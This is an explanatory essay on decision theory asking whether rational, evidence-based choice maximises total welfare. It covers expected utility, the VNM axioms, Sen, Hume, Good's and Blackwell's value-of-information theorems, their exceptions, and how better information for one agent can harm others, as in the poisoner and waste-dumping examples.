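# Whether rational, evidence-based choice maximises welfare, and whether sociopathic preferences can be rational

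## The question and the terms it depends on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anyone able to deliberate and act, should choose given what it wants and believes. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on it, and it centres on the rational chooser, who weighs the evidence and chooses accordingly. The question here is whether someone who reasons well and uses the best evidence must choose what is best for everyone. If so, bad choices would come only from ignorance or muddled thinking. Decision theory can answer this question fairly exactly.

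Welfare is how well life goes for someone. Total welfare combines the welfare of everybody a choice affects, using a stated rule (simple addition, for now). The option that is "best for everyone", or welfare-maximising, is the available option with the highest expected total welfare. We use expected welfare so that a choice isn't judged by luck. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) gives the example of King Carl of Sweden, who in 1700 attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision turned out right but was still irrational, since he had no good reason to expect to win. Sound choices can likewise end badly. Nobody disputes this, but it leaves open whether a good reasoner must at least aim for the welfare-maximising option.

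### Believing well and choosing well

"Reasoning well" covers two abilities. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality illustrates an epistemic failure with someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. An instrumental failure occurs when someone intends to buy groceries today and knows what that requires, but does not intend to do it.

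A person can have either ability without the other. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* (Sinhababu 2011) discusses at length an example invented by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Howard is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He knows this and agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle, but he refuses because injections horrify him. His beliefs are faultless, but his choice defeats what he accepts is his own good. Someone who drinks petrol believing it is gin makes a choice that suits their aim given that belief, but the belief is false.

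Neither definition mentions other people. The word "rational" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* begins by separating the question of whether an agent ought to have an attitude from the question of whether that attitude coheres with the agent's other attitudes. People who disagree about whether a callous chooser can be rational are sometimes just answering different questions.

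### Expected utility

Decision theorists use numbers to make "effective means to one's ends" precise. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the orthodox view, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

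In an example from crazy88, someone with no money can take a million dollars for sure or accept a gamble with an even chance of three million or nothing. The gamble has the higher average payoff, at 1.5 million dollars. But the first million would change this person's life and the next two would matter much less, so suppose the utilities of nothing, one million and three million are 0, 1,000 and 1,500. The sure million then has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble has 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 0 = 750, so taking the sure million is the rational choice for this person. Someone keener on very large sums would assign different utilities and might rationally gamble.

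The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) derives utilities by offering the agent lotteries. If you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that you consider exactly as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok is 4, but your preferences are the same.

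A utility number constructed this way records only where an outcome stands in one person's preferences. It need not measure happiness, money or self-interest. Two people may both place Bangkok at 3/4 even though one loves Cardiff and the other thinks it merely the least bad option. Adding up the utilities that the lotteries reveal therefore gives total welfare only if further assumptions put everyone's numbers on a common scale.

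The probabilities can also be interpreted in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, they may be the agent's actual degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The last reading suits this question, which concerns people who use the best evidence. It assumes the agent has no epistemic faults, so anything that goes wrong for other people must have another cause.

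### The axioms and what they leave open

Why should anyone maximise expected utility? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They began with preferences over lotteries and laid down conditions, or axioms, that rational preferences should meet. In words, the four conditions in the usual list are:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
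- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then the agent finds C at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, the preference survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

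According to LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a preference relation that meets these conditions can always be represented as maximising the expected value of some real-valued utility function. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists but does not specify which outcomes it ranks higher.

The usual defence of Transitivity has the same limit. Imagine an agent who finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, this agent will trade it for B, then trade B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. The agent now has A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the process. Decision theorists call this a money pump. It counts as an argument for Transitivity because the agent ends up worse off by their own standards. An agent who cares nothing for others but whose preferences rank options consistently can't be exploited this way.

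Some critics of the axioms doubt that rationality requires anyone to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, as Completeness demands. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that Transitivity can fail when different features matter in different comparisons, as when speed matters between the first and second cars, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the first and third. Even if these objections succeed, they don't help show that callousness is irrational, because dropping an axiom lets more preferences count as rational.

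The axioms place no limit on which outcomes an agent may favour. An agent can assign numbers to outcomes in any way, however odious, and still satisfy the axioms if it ranks lotteries by their expected number. Numbers fall into a single order, so Completeness and Transitivity hold. As the chance of the better prize rises from zero to one, the expected number passes through every value between those of the two prizes, so Continuity holds. Mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries in equal proportion shrinks the difference between their expected numbers without changing its sign, so Independence holds.

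For example, a landowner can lease a field to a clinic or a quarry. The clinic would raise her own welfare by 2 and her neighbours' total welfare by 10. The quarry would give her an equal chance of gaining 6 or nothing, an average of 3, and would certainly lower her neighbours' total welfare by 4. (These figures assume a common scale for comparing different people's welfare, which utility functions do not supply.) Her utility is her own welfare plus *w* times her neighbours' welfare, where *w* is the weight she gives to their welfare.

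| Weight on the neighbours (*w*) | Expected utility of the clinic | Expected utility of the quarry | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Clinic |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Quarry |
| −1 | 2 − 10 = −8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Quarry |

All three versions of the landowner hold the same beliefs on the same evidence, calculate correctly, and have preferences that meet all four axioms. But only the first chooses the welfare-maximising option. The second knows what the quarry will do to her neighbours and does not care, and the third counts their loss as one of the quarry's benefits.

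One such case is enough to show that good reasoning with good evidence does not necessarily lead to the choice that is best for everyone, if "rational" means epistemically and instrumentally rational in the senses just given. The opposite conclusion requires a more demanding definition of "rational", and several philosophers have argued for one. The case does not show how common such landowners are. Nor does it support the idea that rationality favours them, because the landowner with a weight of 1 is exactly as rational as the others.

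### Utility, one's own welfare and everyone's

An agent's utility, her own welfare and everyone's welfare are three different things. People who expect rational choice to serve the general good often reason in two steps that confuse them. They assume first that a rational person pursues her own welfare, which confuses her utility with her welfare. They then assume that everyone's pursuit of their own welfare works out well for all, which confuses her welfare with everyone's. The quarry shows the second confusion clearly. The first is easier to miss because "utility" sounds like a word for personal benefit.

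In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) attacked the first step. He distinguished two ways in which other people can enter someone's choices. Sympathy is concern for others that affects one's own welfare, so that one feels worse when they suffer and better when they are happy. Commitment is a willingness to choose an act that one expects to be worse for oneself than an available alternative. A man who pays for his sister's operation because her pain keeps him awake is acting from sympathy, and the payment may well be good for him. If he pays into a strike fund that he never expects to draw on, and would have slept just as well if he had kept the money, he is acting from commitment.

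Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, judges sympathy to be less of a threat than commitment to orthodox rational choice theory. A sympathetic person can still maximise their own welfare, which depends partly on how other people fare. Commitment breaks the link between a person's choices and their own welfare.

An economist can try to restore the link between choice and welfare by defining welfare in terms of choice. If preference is whatever a person's choices reveal, and welfare is the satisfaction of preference, then the contributor to the strike fund was serving himself after all, as everyone always is. The abstract to the Greek translation of Sen's essay, *Rational fools* (2015), calls this definitional egoism and objects that it yields an arbitrarily narrow definition of rationality. Definitional egoism also makes the claim that people are selfish empty, since no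 conceivable act could count against it. It is better to let the utility function represent everything the person cares about, including commitments, and to stop treating it as a measure of how well that person's life is going.

Sen wanted more structure than a single ranking could give. John Harsanyi had already proposed two orderings for each person, one for personal preferences and one for ethical ones. As the essay *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts, Sen replied that this provides no basis for choosing when the two conflict, and suggested ranking the rankings themselves, so that a person can have a view about which preferences it would be better to act on. Someone with one all-purpose ordering and no use for such distinctions may be perfectly consistent, but Sen still thought him foolish, even "close to being a social moron". In Sen's view, consistency is not enough to make someone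 rational.

Some critics of economics also confuse rationality with selfishness. Zaman, in *Is it rational to be a sociopath?*, argues that ordinary speakers would call sociopathic the behaviour that economists call rational. He says textbooks start with the bland claim that people make the best decisions they can, which readers accept, and then apply the model as though "best" meant maximising utility. He is right to object when a model's user includes only private gain in the utility function without saying so. But the callousness then comes from what the function includes, not from maximising it. Zaman also appeals to experiments in which people cooperate far more than economists predicted. These are evidence against selfish utility functions but not against the four axioms, because an agent who values cooperation for its own sake can satisfy all four.

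### Hume and the scratched finger

The best-known statement that reason sets no limits on what people may want is much older than the axioms. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. The line is often quoted alone, but it is easier to understand with the argument before it.

Hume holds that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that an idea is false when it disagrees with the thing it represents. A passion represents nothing, so it cannot contradict the truth. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does. A passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person who feels it chooses means that will not achieve the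 end. Even then, the fault lies in the judgement. Someone who would let the world burn to spare a finger, and who has no false beliefs about what either involves, has made neither mistake.

Hume immediately gives two more examples, which rule out reading him as a defender of selfishness. He says it is not contrary to reason for a person to choose his own total ruin to prevent the least uneasiness of a complete stranger, or to prefer his own acknowledged lesser good to his greater, as Howard does when he refuses the injections.

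Many philosophers have drawn an instrumental theory of rationality from this. In Sinhababu's modern version, it is rational for agents to do whatever maximises expected desire satisfaction. On that theory, the man who protects his finger acts rationally, provided his desires really do favour protecting it. Robert Sugden (2006) argues in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* that Hume held no such theory and denied that actions can be rational or irrational. On this reading, desires are primitive motivations without propositional content, so they are not subject to the consistency requirements that apply to propositions.

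The text strongly supports Sugden. In *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences* (2020), he cites a later passage of the *Treatise* in which Hume says that passions, volitions and actions can be neither contrary nor conformable to reason. So when Hume says that the man who sacrifices the world for his finger does not act contrary to reason, he does not mean that the man is rational, because on this view no choice is rational.

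Korsgaard objects that Hume identifies a person's end with what the person wants most, and infers what the person wants most from what the person does, so that nobody could ever fail to take the means to their ends. Howard's refusal would just show that he wanted to avoid needles more than he wanted to live. Sinhababu answers for the modern Humean by separating two measures of desire. The force of a desire at the moment of action determines what Howard does, and the vivid thought of the needle inflates the force of his desire to avoid it. The underlying, dispositional strength of his desires determines what it would be rational for him to do. This is a plausible repair, and an instrumental theory needs something like it if "rational" is to be more than a label for whatever people do. On Sugden's reading, Hume needs no such repair because he offered no theory of rational action.

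So Hume is a good authority only for the weaker claim that facts and logic alone do not forbid callous choices. The stronger claim, that such choices can be rational, rests on modern decision theory, and the landowner's case supports it without relying on Hume.

### Sociopathic preferences

The landowner's second and third versions have sociopathic preferences, which give other people's welfare no weight or negative weight. In Sen's terms, an agent who gives it no weight has neither sympathy nor commitment. Other people's suffering neither makes the agent feel worse nor matters to the agent on principle. An agent who gives it negative weight will give something up to see others worse off.

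The definition concerns what an agent values for its own sake, so it allows any amount of attention to other people as a means to the agent's ends. A landowner with a weight of zero would choose the clinic if she expected angry neighbours to block the quarry's road. She might also be a reliable employer and a courteous correspondent for as long as it benefited her.

The abstract type is also a theoretical description, not a diagnosis. Psychopathy, as psychologists measure it, is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and, on many scales, impulsiveness. The abstract type is not impulsive, because it is defined as someone who weighs options as patiently as a scrupulous altruist would. A person could score high on a scale that includes impulsiveness and, like Howard, keep defeating his own aims.

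## What better information does for a single decision-maker

The landowner chose between the clinic and the quarry without knowing how good the stone was. Suppose a surveyor offers to tell her for free before she chooses. If she gives her neighbours' welfare no weight, she will quarry if the stone is good, for a gain of 6, and lease to the clinic if it is bad, for a gain of 2. The two findings are equally likely, so her expected gain rises from 3 to 4. The other two versions of the landowner would make the same choice whatever the surveyor found, so the survey would neither help nor harm them.

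In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that this holds generally. For an agent who maximises expected utility, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if the information might change what the agent does. This gain is called the value of information. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version of the idea in two unpublished pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

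### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must pick one act from a list, and her utility depends on the act and the state of the world. She can pick now, or learn the answer to some question first. The philosopher Schwarz sets out the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* before attacking it. In words, it runs as follows.

1. The expected utility of an act now is the average of its utilities across the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.
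2. The probability of a state is also an average. It is the state's probability given each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer. So an act's expected utility now equals the average, across the answers, of the expected utility it would have once the agent knew the answer.
3. An agent who chooses now must take a single act to cover every answer. She takes the one with the highest average, so choosing now is worth the *maximum of an average*: the maximum, over acts *a*, of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* given *e*), where the sum runs over the answers *e*.
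4. An agent who learns first can take a different act after each answer, and takes the best one each time. Learning first is therefore worth the *average of the maxima*: Σ P(*e*) × (the maximum, over acts *a*, of EU(*a* given *e*)).
5. Let *b* be the act she would choose now. After any answer, the best act is at least as good as *b*, because *b* is still on the list. Averaging across the answers preserves this, so learning first is worth at least as much as choosing now.

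The gain is strictly positive if, after some answer that has a chance of coming up, another act beats *b*.

The theorem concerns what the agent can expect before she learns anything. A particular answer can still be bad news or lead her to an act that turns out worse. Bradley and Steele (2016) point out in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's proof shows we should look for new evidence when it is free, and not, as Good thought, that we should base our beliefs on all the evidence we have.

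### The physician and the poisoner

A physician has a dose that may help a patient but is lethal with probability 0.4. She scores +1 for giving a safe dose, −1 for giving a lethal one and 0 for withholding it. A free test would show with certainty whether the dose is safe. We can set out her position in a table, as Bradley and Steele do to illustrate the proof, with a row for each act and a column for each result.

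| Physician's act | Result "safe" (probability 0.6) | Result "lethal" (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, she chooses the action with the larger number in the last column and expects 0.2. With it, she chooses the action with the larger number in each result column, giving a safe dose and withholding a lethal one. She then expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the test is worth 0.4 to her.

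A poisoner has the same dose and beliefs, but his scores for giving it are reversed, with +1 if it kills and −1 if it helps. Without the test, giving the dose would score −0.2 on average, so he withholds it and scores 0. With the test, he gives the dose only when it is lethal and expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the test is worth 0.4 to him too.

We now score the patient as the physician does. The middle column shows the results for a test that is right only 80% of the time for each kind of dose.

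| Expected score | No test | Test right 80% of the time | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Poisoner | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Physician's patient | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Poisoner's patient | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Without a test, the physician's patient dies with probability 0.4, while the poisoner's patient is safe because the poisoner isn't confident enough to try. The perfect test makes the physician's patient safe and puts the poisoner's in danger.

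The physician and the poisoner gain equally from any test. We can multiply the probability of each result by the physician's expected score for giving the dose after that result. If the product is positive, she gives the dose and gets that amount, while the poisoner withholds it and gets nothing. If the product is negative, she withholds the dose and gets nothing, while the poisoner gives it and gets the same amount with the sign reversed. Her total minus his is therefore the sum of all the products. That sum is 0.2 with any test or with none, so a test that raises her expected score raises his by the same amount.

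Kant used the same pair of characters in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) to illustrate what he called imperatives of skill, which tell someone how to reach an end and leave aside whether the end is rational or good. He wrote that the physician's instructions for curing a patient and the poisoner's for killing him are "to this extent of equal worth", because each achieves its aim perfectly. He added that parents have their children learn many skills because they can't know which ends the children will later have, and that they commonly neglect to teach them to judge whether those ends are worth having. Like those skills, the test is useful for many different ends. Kant's remark, like Good's theorem, is about means. He still thought poisoning is contrary to reason, since he held that reason is also the source of moral commands that bind people whatever they want.

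Information helps people with opposite aims because of how the best expected score an agent can get varies with *p*, the probability that the dose is lethal. The physician's best score falls as 1 − 2*p* until *p* reaches 0.5 and is zero from there on. The poisoner's is zero until 0.5 and then rises as 2*p* − 1. Each act's expected score is a straight line, and the agent always follows the highest line, so the resulting curve is convex, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards. Changing an agent's aims moves the bends, but as Tamuz (2026) notes in *The Value and Cost of Information*, the best expected utility an agent can get, plotted against her belief, is convex whatever her utility function. The perfect test moves *p* from 0.4 to either 0 or 1, but the average of the possible new values is still 0.4, since no one can expect evidence to push their beliefs in a particular direction.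 On a convex curve, the average height at those two points is at least the height at 0.4, so both agents can expect to do at least as well with the test as without it.

What the information does to other people has no such general direction. It harms the poisoner's patient, but the survey helps the neighbours of the landowner who ignores them. Without it they were certain to lose 4. With it, she has an even chance of finding bad stone and leasing to the clinic, which would bring them 10, so they now expect 3. She has not become any kinder. (Malice isn't needed for harm either, as ordinary self-interest can be enough.)

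### Blackwell's theorem

Good's theorem compares some information with none. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker. He used "experiment" to mean anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, such as a blood test or a surveyor's report. One experiment is a garbling of another if someone could reproduce its signal by adding random noise to the other's signal, without learning anything more about the state.

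QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example of a test with three readings, low, middle and high. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first state of the world, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the second. An assistant who sees the reading writes down "first state" for low and "second state" for high, and tosses a coin for middle. The note is correct 75% of the time in either state (0.6 plus half of 0.3). It is a garbling of the test, and nobody could recover the original reading from it. If the two states were initially equally likely, a low reading would raise the probability of the first state to 6/7, while the note could raise it only to 3/4.

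Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is at least as useful as another to every expected-utility maximiser exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. It is easy to prove that a garbling is never more useful than the original, because someone with the original can garble its signal privately and then do whatever they would have done with the garbled one. The converse is harder to prove and more surprising. If no garbling turns the first experiment into the second, the second is worth more in at least one decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the converse only for two possible states, and he proved the general case in 1953.

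The 80% test in the table above is a garbling of the perfect one, since anyone can reproduce it by taking the perfect result and reversing it at random one time in five. By Blackwell's theorem, no agent whose choice depends on whether the dose is lethal could do better with the 80% test than with the perfect one. The theorem holds whatever the utility function rewards, so it applies to both the poisoner and the physician.

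Many pairs of experiments are not related in this way, and which of the two is worth more then depends on a person's aims. Suppose one test flags every lethal dose but also flags half of the safe ones. Another flags no safe doses but misses half of the lethal ones. The first test is worth 0.1 to the physician and the second is worth 0.2. A more cautious physician, who scores a lethal dose at −10, would never give the dose untested. To her the first test is worth 0.3, because an unflagged dose is certain to be safe, and the second is worth nothing, because an unflagged dose still has a one in four chance of being lethal. The poisoner assigns each test the same value as the first physician does, and so ranks the tests in the same order, even though the two physicians rank them differently.

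### What the proof assumes

Good's proof is valid, but it relies on several assumptions about the agent and the information:

- Learning costs nothing in money, time or effort.
- Knowing the answer doesn't change how good or bad the outcomes are.
- Finding out doesn't change the state of the world or the acts available, and isn't itself a sign of which state is the actual one.
- The agent has a single precise probability for each state.
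- The agent revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule, which means that the new probability of a state is its old probability conditional on what the agent has learned. The agent also knows in advance that this will happen.
- The agent maximises expected utility before and after learning.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to become certain of anything. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers observations that only make a proposition more probable, such as a glimpse in poor light. The proof assumes that the agent regards the coming change of belief as genuine learning. For example, her present probability for rain, on the supposition that her future probability for rain will be 0.7, must also be 0.7. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to another way of updating on uncertain evidence, which represents the evidence by how much more likely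 it is under one hypothesis than under another.

### Exceptions in ordinary decisions

The most common exception is cost. A test worth 0.4 is not worth taking if it costs 0.5, and waiting for results can also do harm. Skyrms notes that if free information never ran out, an agent who always waited for more would never act.

Investigating something can also change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, imagines someone who may bet tomorrow that a car holds more than ten gallons of petrol. Starting the engine to read the gauge burns some of the fuel, which could lose the bettor more than the reading is worth. Pruss distinguishes learning the result of an earlier coin toss from having the coin tossed again. In the second case there is no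 result to learn unless someone performs the experiment. Good's theorem therefore does not apply directly, and Pruss adds the condition that performing the experiment, apart from learning its result, leaves the value of every option unchanged. Most medical and scientific tests come close enough to meeting this condition, but a test that used up half the vial would not.

Knowledge can spoil an outcome too. In Schwarz's first counterexample, you would rather read a crime novel than a biography because you enjoy the suspense. If you first read a plot summary that names the villain, you will prefer the biography, and you would have been better off not looking. Bradley and Steele, who mention the novel and a surprise party, hold that such information isn't really free, because it changes the utility of the outcomes. Schwarz thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that the proof assumes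 you learn only who the villain is. You also learn that you know, and that ruins the book. He is right that realistic learning always brings this extra knowledge. It is harmless in the physician's case, since knowing what a dose is doesn't change how lethal it is, but it matters when people care about surprise, hope or peace of mind.

A more serious everyday exception is misjudging the evidence. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example in which a risky act gains 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one, while a safe act pays 0. The risk is worth taking only if the good state's probability exceeds 3/5. That probability starts at 1/2, and favourable news should raise it to 9/16, which isn't enough. Someone who overreacts and raises it to 5/8 will take the risk and lose 1.875 on average each time. Without the news, they would have chosen the safe act and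 lost nothing. For any agent who overreacts, information does harm in at least one decision, and Whitmeyer notes that the loss has no upper limit.

Underreaction is a milder error, because if someone's new belief always lies between the old one and the correct one, having some information is never worse than having none. But more information can still be worse than less. Whitmeyer takes an agent who moves only halfway to the correct belief and faces the same choice. A coarse signal that should lead to a probability of 0 or 3/4 is worth 5 to this agent. A finer signal that should lead to 0, 5/8 or 7/8 is worth only about 4.6, because when the correct belief is 5/8 the agent stops at 9/16 and wrongly plays safe. Whitmeyer proves that Bayes's rule guarantees that more information never hurts and is always strictly useful in some decision, and that no rule that systematically distorts correct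 beliefs guarantees both. People do make such errors, so this exception deserves more attention in practice than those that depend on unusual set-ups.

An agent who foresees that evidence will seriously distort their beliefs may have good reason to block it. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. Ulysses has his crew stop their ears and tie him to the mast because he doesn't regard this change of belief as learning.

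### Choices that someone has predicted

Schwarz's other counterexamples involve someone who has predicted what the agent will do. In one, you must take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will notice that you looked, conclude that she predicted it and take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth only $0.50. So you should not look, even though looking is free and the weather is irrelevant.

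In another case, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks you would take if you had no evidence. An onlooker hands you a note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is correct. If you don't read it, you can expect the full dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and expect $0.90.

These two cases assume causal decision theory, on which an agent should judge acts by what they would cause. On the rival theory, evidential decision theory, she should judge acts by what they are evidence for. This theory fails in a case that Skyrms and Schwarz both discuss. In Newcomb's problem, you may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor also lets you look inside the opaque box first. An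 evidential decision theorist will refuse, because after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory but holds for causal decision theory. Schwarz calls that argument "hand-wavy" and uses two box cases to argue that the theorem fails for causal decision theory too. The cases do show that the theorem needs a stronger independence condition than its usual statement suggests, because whether the agent looks can be evidence about the state, and what the agent would choose without looking can be part of the state. But in both cases somebody has arranged the payoffs using a good forecast of the agent's behaviour, which nobody does when the agent is testing a vial. The nearest ordinary cases are those in which a rival anticipates what the agent will find out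 and prepares for it.

### Imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk

The remaining exceptions concern agents who depart from orthodox decision theory in ways that some philosophers consider rational. Many people could honestly give only a range for the probability that a new drug is safe. Decision theorists represent such a person with a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Bradley and Steele show that a person represented this way can prefer not to receive free evidence.

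Two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles in total, but you don't know how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. You can bet on black, which wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the colours are divided, the probability of black is 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Now suppose you can learn which urn the coin selected before you bet. That urn might hold any number of black marbles from zero to ten, so your probability for black spreads from 1/2 to the whole range between 0 and 1, an effect called dilation. The bet's expected value now ranges from −1 to 3.

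What happens next depends on how you choose when you have a range. Under a rule called gamma-maximin, you pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest. You will then refuse the bet whichever urn you hear about, and end up with 0. Since you can foresee this, you should pay anything less than 1 to avoid being told. Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee. One member is sure the first urn holds all the black marbles, and another is sure the second does. Each would welcome the information if she could then decide alone. But both know that the committee, once informed, will disagree and turn down a bet they now agree is good.

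Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they also think that imprecise beliefs can be rational. They therefore favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability function in the set representing the agent's beliefs. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits it. This seems the best available answer for agents with imprecise beliefs, but it is weaker than Good's theorem, which shows that paying would be a mistake for agents with precise probabilities.

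The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative to expected utility for people who care especially about how badly a gamble might turn out. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes the weight of an outcome in her theory as depending on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. Her formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability *p* of getting at least that much. Expected utility uses *p* itself, whereas a function such as *p*² makes improvements count for less unless they are certain.

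*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses this function in an example with a hundred lottery tickets. A safe option pays $1,000 on any ticket. A risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, the safe option scores 1,000 and the risky one scores 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so she prefers the safe option.

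Suppose she can first learn whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky option offers a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which scores about 1,653, and she will switch to it. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Learning therefore amounts to taking the risky option, which she now considers worse, and she would give up almost $10 to avoid finding out. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain that relevant evidence nearly always risks being "instrumentally misleading", meaning that it makes it reasonable to choose an act that turns out worse than the one the agent would otherwise have chosen. Here, the evidence is misleading if she holds ticket 1. For an expected-utility maximiser, the chance of being guided to a better act always outweighs this danger, but for a risk-avoidant agent it may not.

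An agent who can keep to a plan can avoid the loss by resolving to take the safe option whatever she learns. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this solution somewhat trivial, and it does little to show why she should want the information. If Buchak's agents are rational, rational people may sometimes avoid free evidence. Anyone who thinks no rational person would do so can treat the example as an argument against Buchak's theory. The loss in this example is only about 1% of the safe prize, so in ordinary decisions with free tests it is a much weaker reason for avoiding information than misjudgement or cost.

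### The exceptions and the agent's aims

These exceptions can arise whether or not the agent's aims are moral. They depend on what it takes to get the information, what the agent believes, how the agent handles risk, and whether looking affects what there is to find. Even the spoiled novel requires only that the agent cares about suspense, and a test could equally spoil the suspense for a poisoner who enjoyed not knowing whether the dose would kill. People also avoid information for other reasons, and callous people may do so as readily as kind ones.

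Overreacting to weak evidence can lower the physician's and the poisoner's expected scores by the same amount. Suppose each has a test that is right only 55% of the time. A result of "lethal" should raise the probability that the dose is lethal from 0.4 to about 0.45. That isn't enough to change either agent's choice, so the test doesn't help them. But suppose both overreact to this result and treat the dose as more likely lethal than not. The physician then withholds doses that she should have given, and her expected score drops from 0.2 to 0.15. The poisoner gives doses that he should have withheld, and his drops from 0 to −0.05. The physician's patient also loses 0.05, while the poisoner's patient gains 0.05, because the doses the poisoner now gives are more often safe than lethal.

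## How better information for one person can leave others worse off

A better test endangered the poisoner's patient because the poisoner wanted him dead. But better information can also harm people when the person who receives it has nothing against them. Suppose a factory owner has a tank of waste. Treating it costs him 4. Dumping it in the river costs him nothing unless an inspector comes, when he pays a fine of 10, and he puts the probability of an inspection at 0.5. Dumping also costs his neighbours downstream 20, but he is indifferent to their loss. Economists call their loss an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser.

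If the owner knows nothing more, dumping has an expected cost of 5, so he treats the waste for 4. If a clerk tells him in advance whether an inspector is coming, he treats the waste when one is and dumps it otherwise.

| Expected payoff | Owner | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tip (he always treats) | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Tip (he dumps when no inspector is coming) | −2 | −10 | −12 |

The owner gains 2 from the tip, as we would expect from Good's theorem, and the neighbours lose 10. Treating the waste costs 4 and prevents damage of 20 whether or not an inspector comes, so the inspection schedule doesn't affect which option is best for everyone. Knowing the schedule only helps the owner dump when he won't have to pay.

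A larger fine wouldn't help, because the informed owner never pays it. The harm also depends little on how much the tip is worth to him. Suppose the clerk is right only 61% of the time. After a tip that no inspector is coming, the owner still faces a 39% chance of a fine. Dumping then has an expected cost of 3.9, which is low enough that he still dumps. On average he gains only 0.05, but the neighbours still lose 10.

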